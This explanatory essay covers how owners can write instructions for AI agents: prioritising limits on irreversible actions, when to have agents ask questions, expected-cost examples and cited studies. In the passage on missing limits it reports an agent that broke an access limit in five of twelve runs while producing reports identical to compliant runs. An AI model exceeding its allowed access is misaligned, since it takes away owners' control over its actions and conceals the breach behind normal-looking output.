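The clauses most worth writing are limits on serious or irreversible actions, such as deleting data, spending money or opening confidential files. Agents rarely ask about such limits, and the harm from a single mistake can outweigh the effort of writing hundreds of clauses. The next priorities are the result the owner wants and any preference that most people wouldn't share. Huang and colleagues suggest a similar order for someone with little time to write, starting with the limits, then the goal, then the information needed to reach it. They did not test whether following this advice improves results.

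Having the agent ask a question is better when the right answer depends on facts the owner can't know in advance. Suppose that in 2 percent of runs, the records agent finds two entries that may belong to the same customer. If it decides for itself whether they match, it is wrong 30 percent of the time, and each mistake costs $200. Over 200 runs, the company can expect to lose $240.

The company can't write a clause that settles in advance whether two particular entries match. If the agent asks without being told to only 12 percent of the time, the company's expected cost is still $216. If the company adds a $9 clause instructing the agent to ask, and the agent obeys 90 percent of the time, the expected cost falls to $69, including the cost of the questions. The company therefore specifies when the agent should ask without specifying the answer.

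The owner can usually leave common conventions, ordinary formatting and easily found information to the agent. Yang and colleagues tested this by having a program choose which of 19 requirements to state. The program left out more than half, including most of the formatting ones. This made the instructions more than 40 percent shorter, and the model met about 4 percent more of the full list, counting both stated and unstated requirements.

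Too little detail about the goal is easy to notice, because the agent returns unfinished work or produces the wrong thing. Missing or unclear context may raise the cost of running the agent. In Huang and colleagues' test, agents with ambiguous context processed 69 percent more text than agents with complete instructions, and succeeded much less often.

Missing limits are harder to detect, because the finished work can look perfect. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's traffic in twelve runs, half with clear limits and half with ambiguous ones. All twelve reports were identical, but in five runs the agent had broken a limit on what it could access. An owner couldn't tell this from the report alone, so she also needs to check the record of what the agent did.

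When instructions are too detailed, the agent costs more to run without producing better results, or it makes mistakes on instructions it used to follow. The owner can remove a clause and repeat the same tasks to see whether anything gets worse. This test works for clauses about addresses, which come up often, but not for clauses about rare disasters. Even without the deletion clause, for example, the records agent would have a 90 percent chance of completing all 200 runs without deleting anything important.
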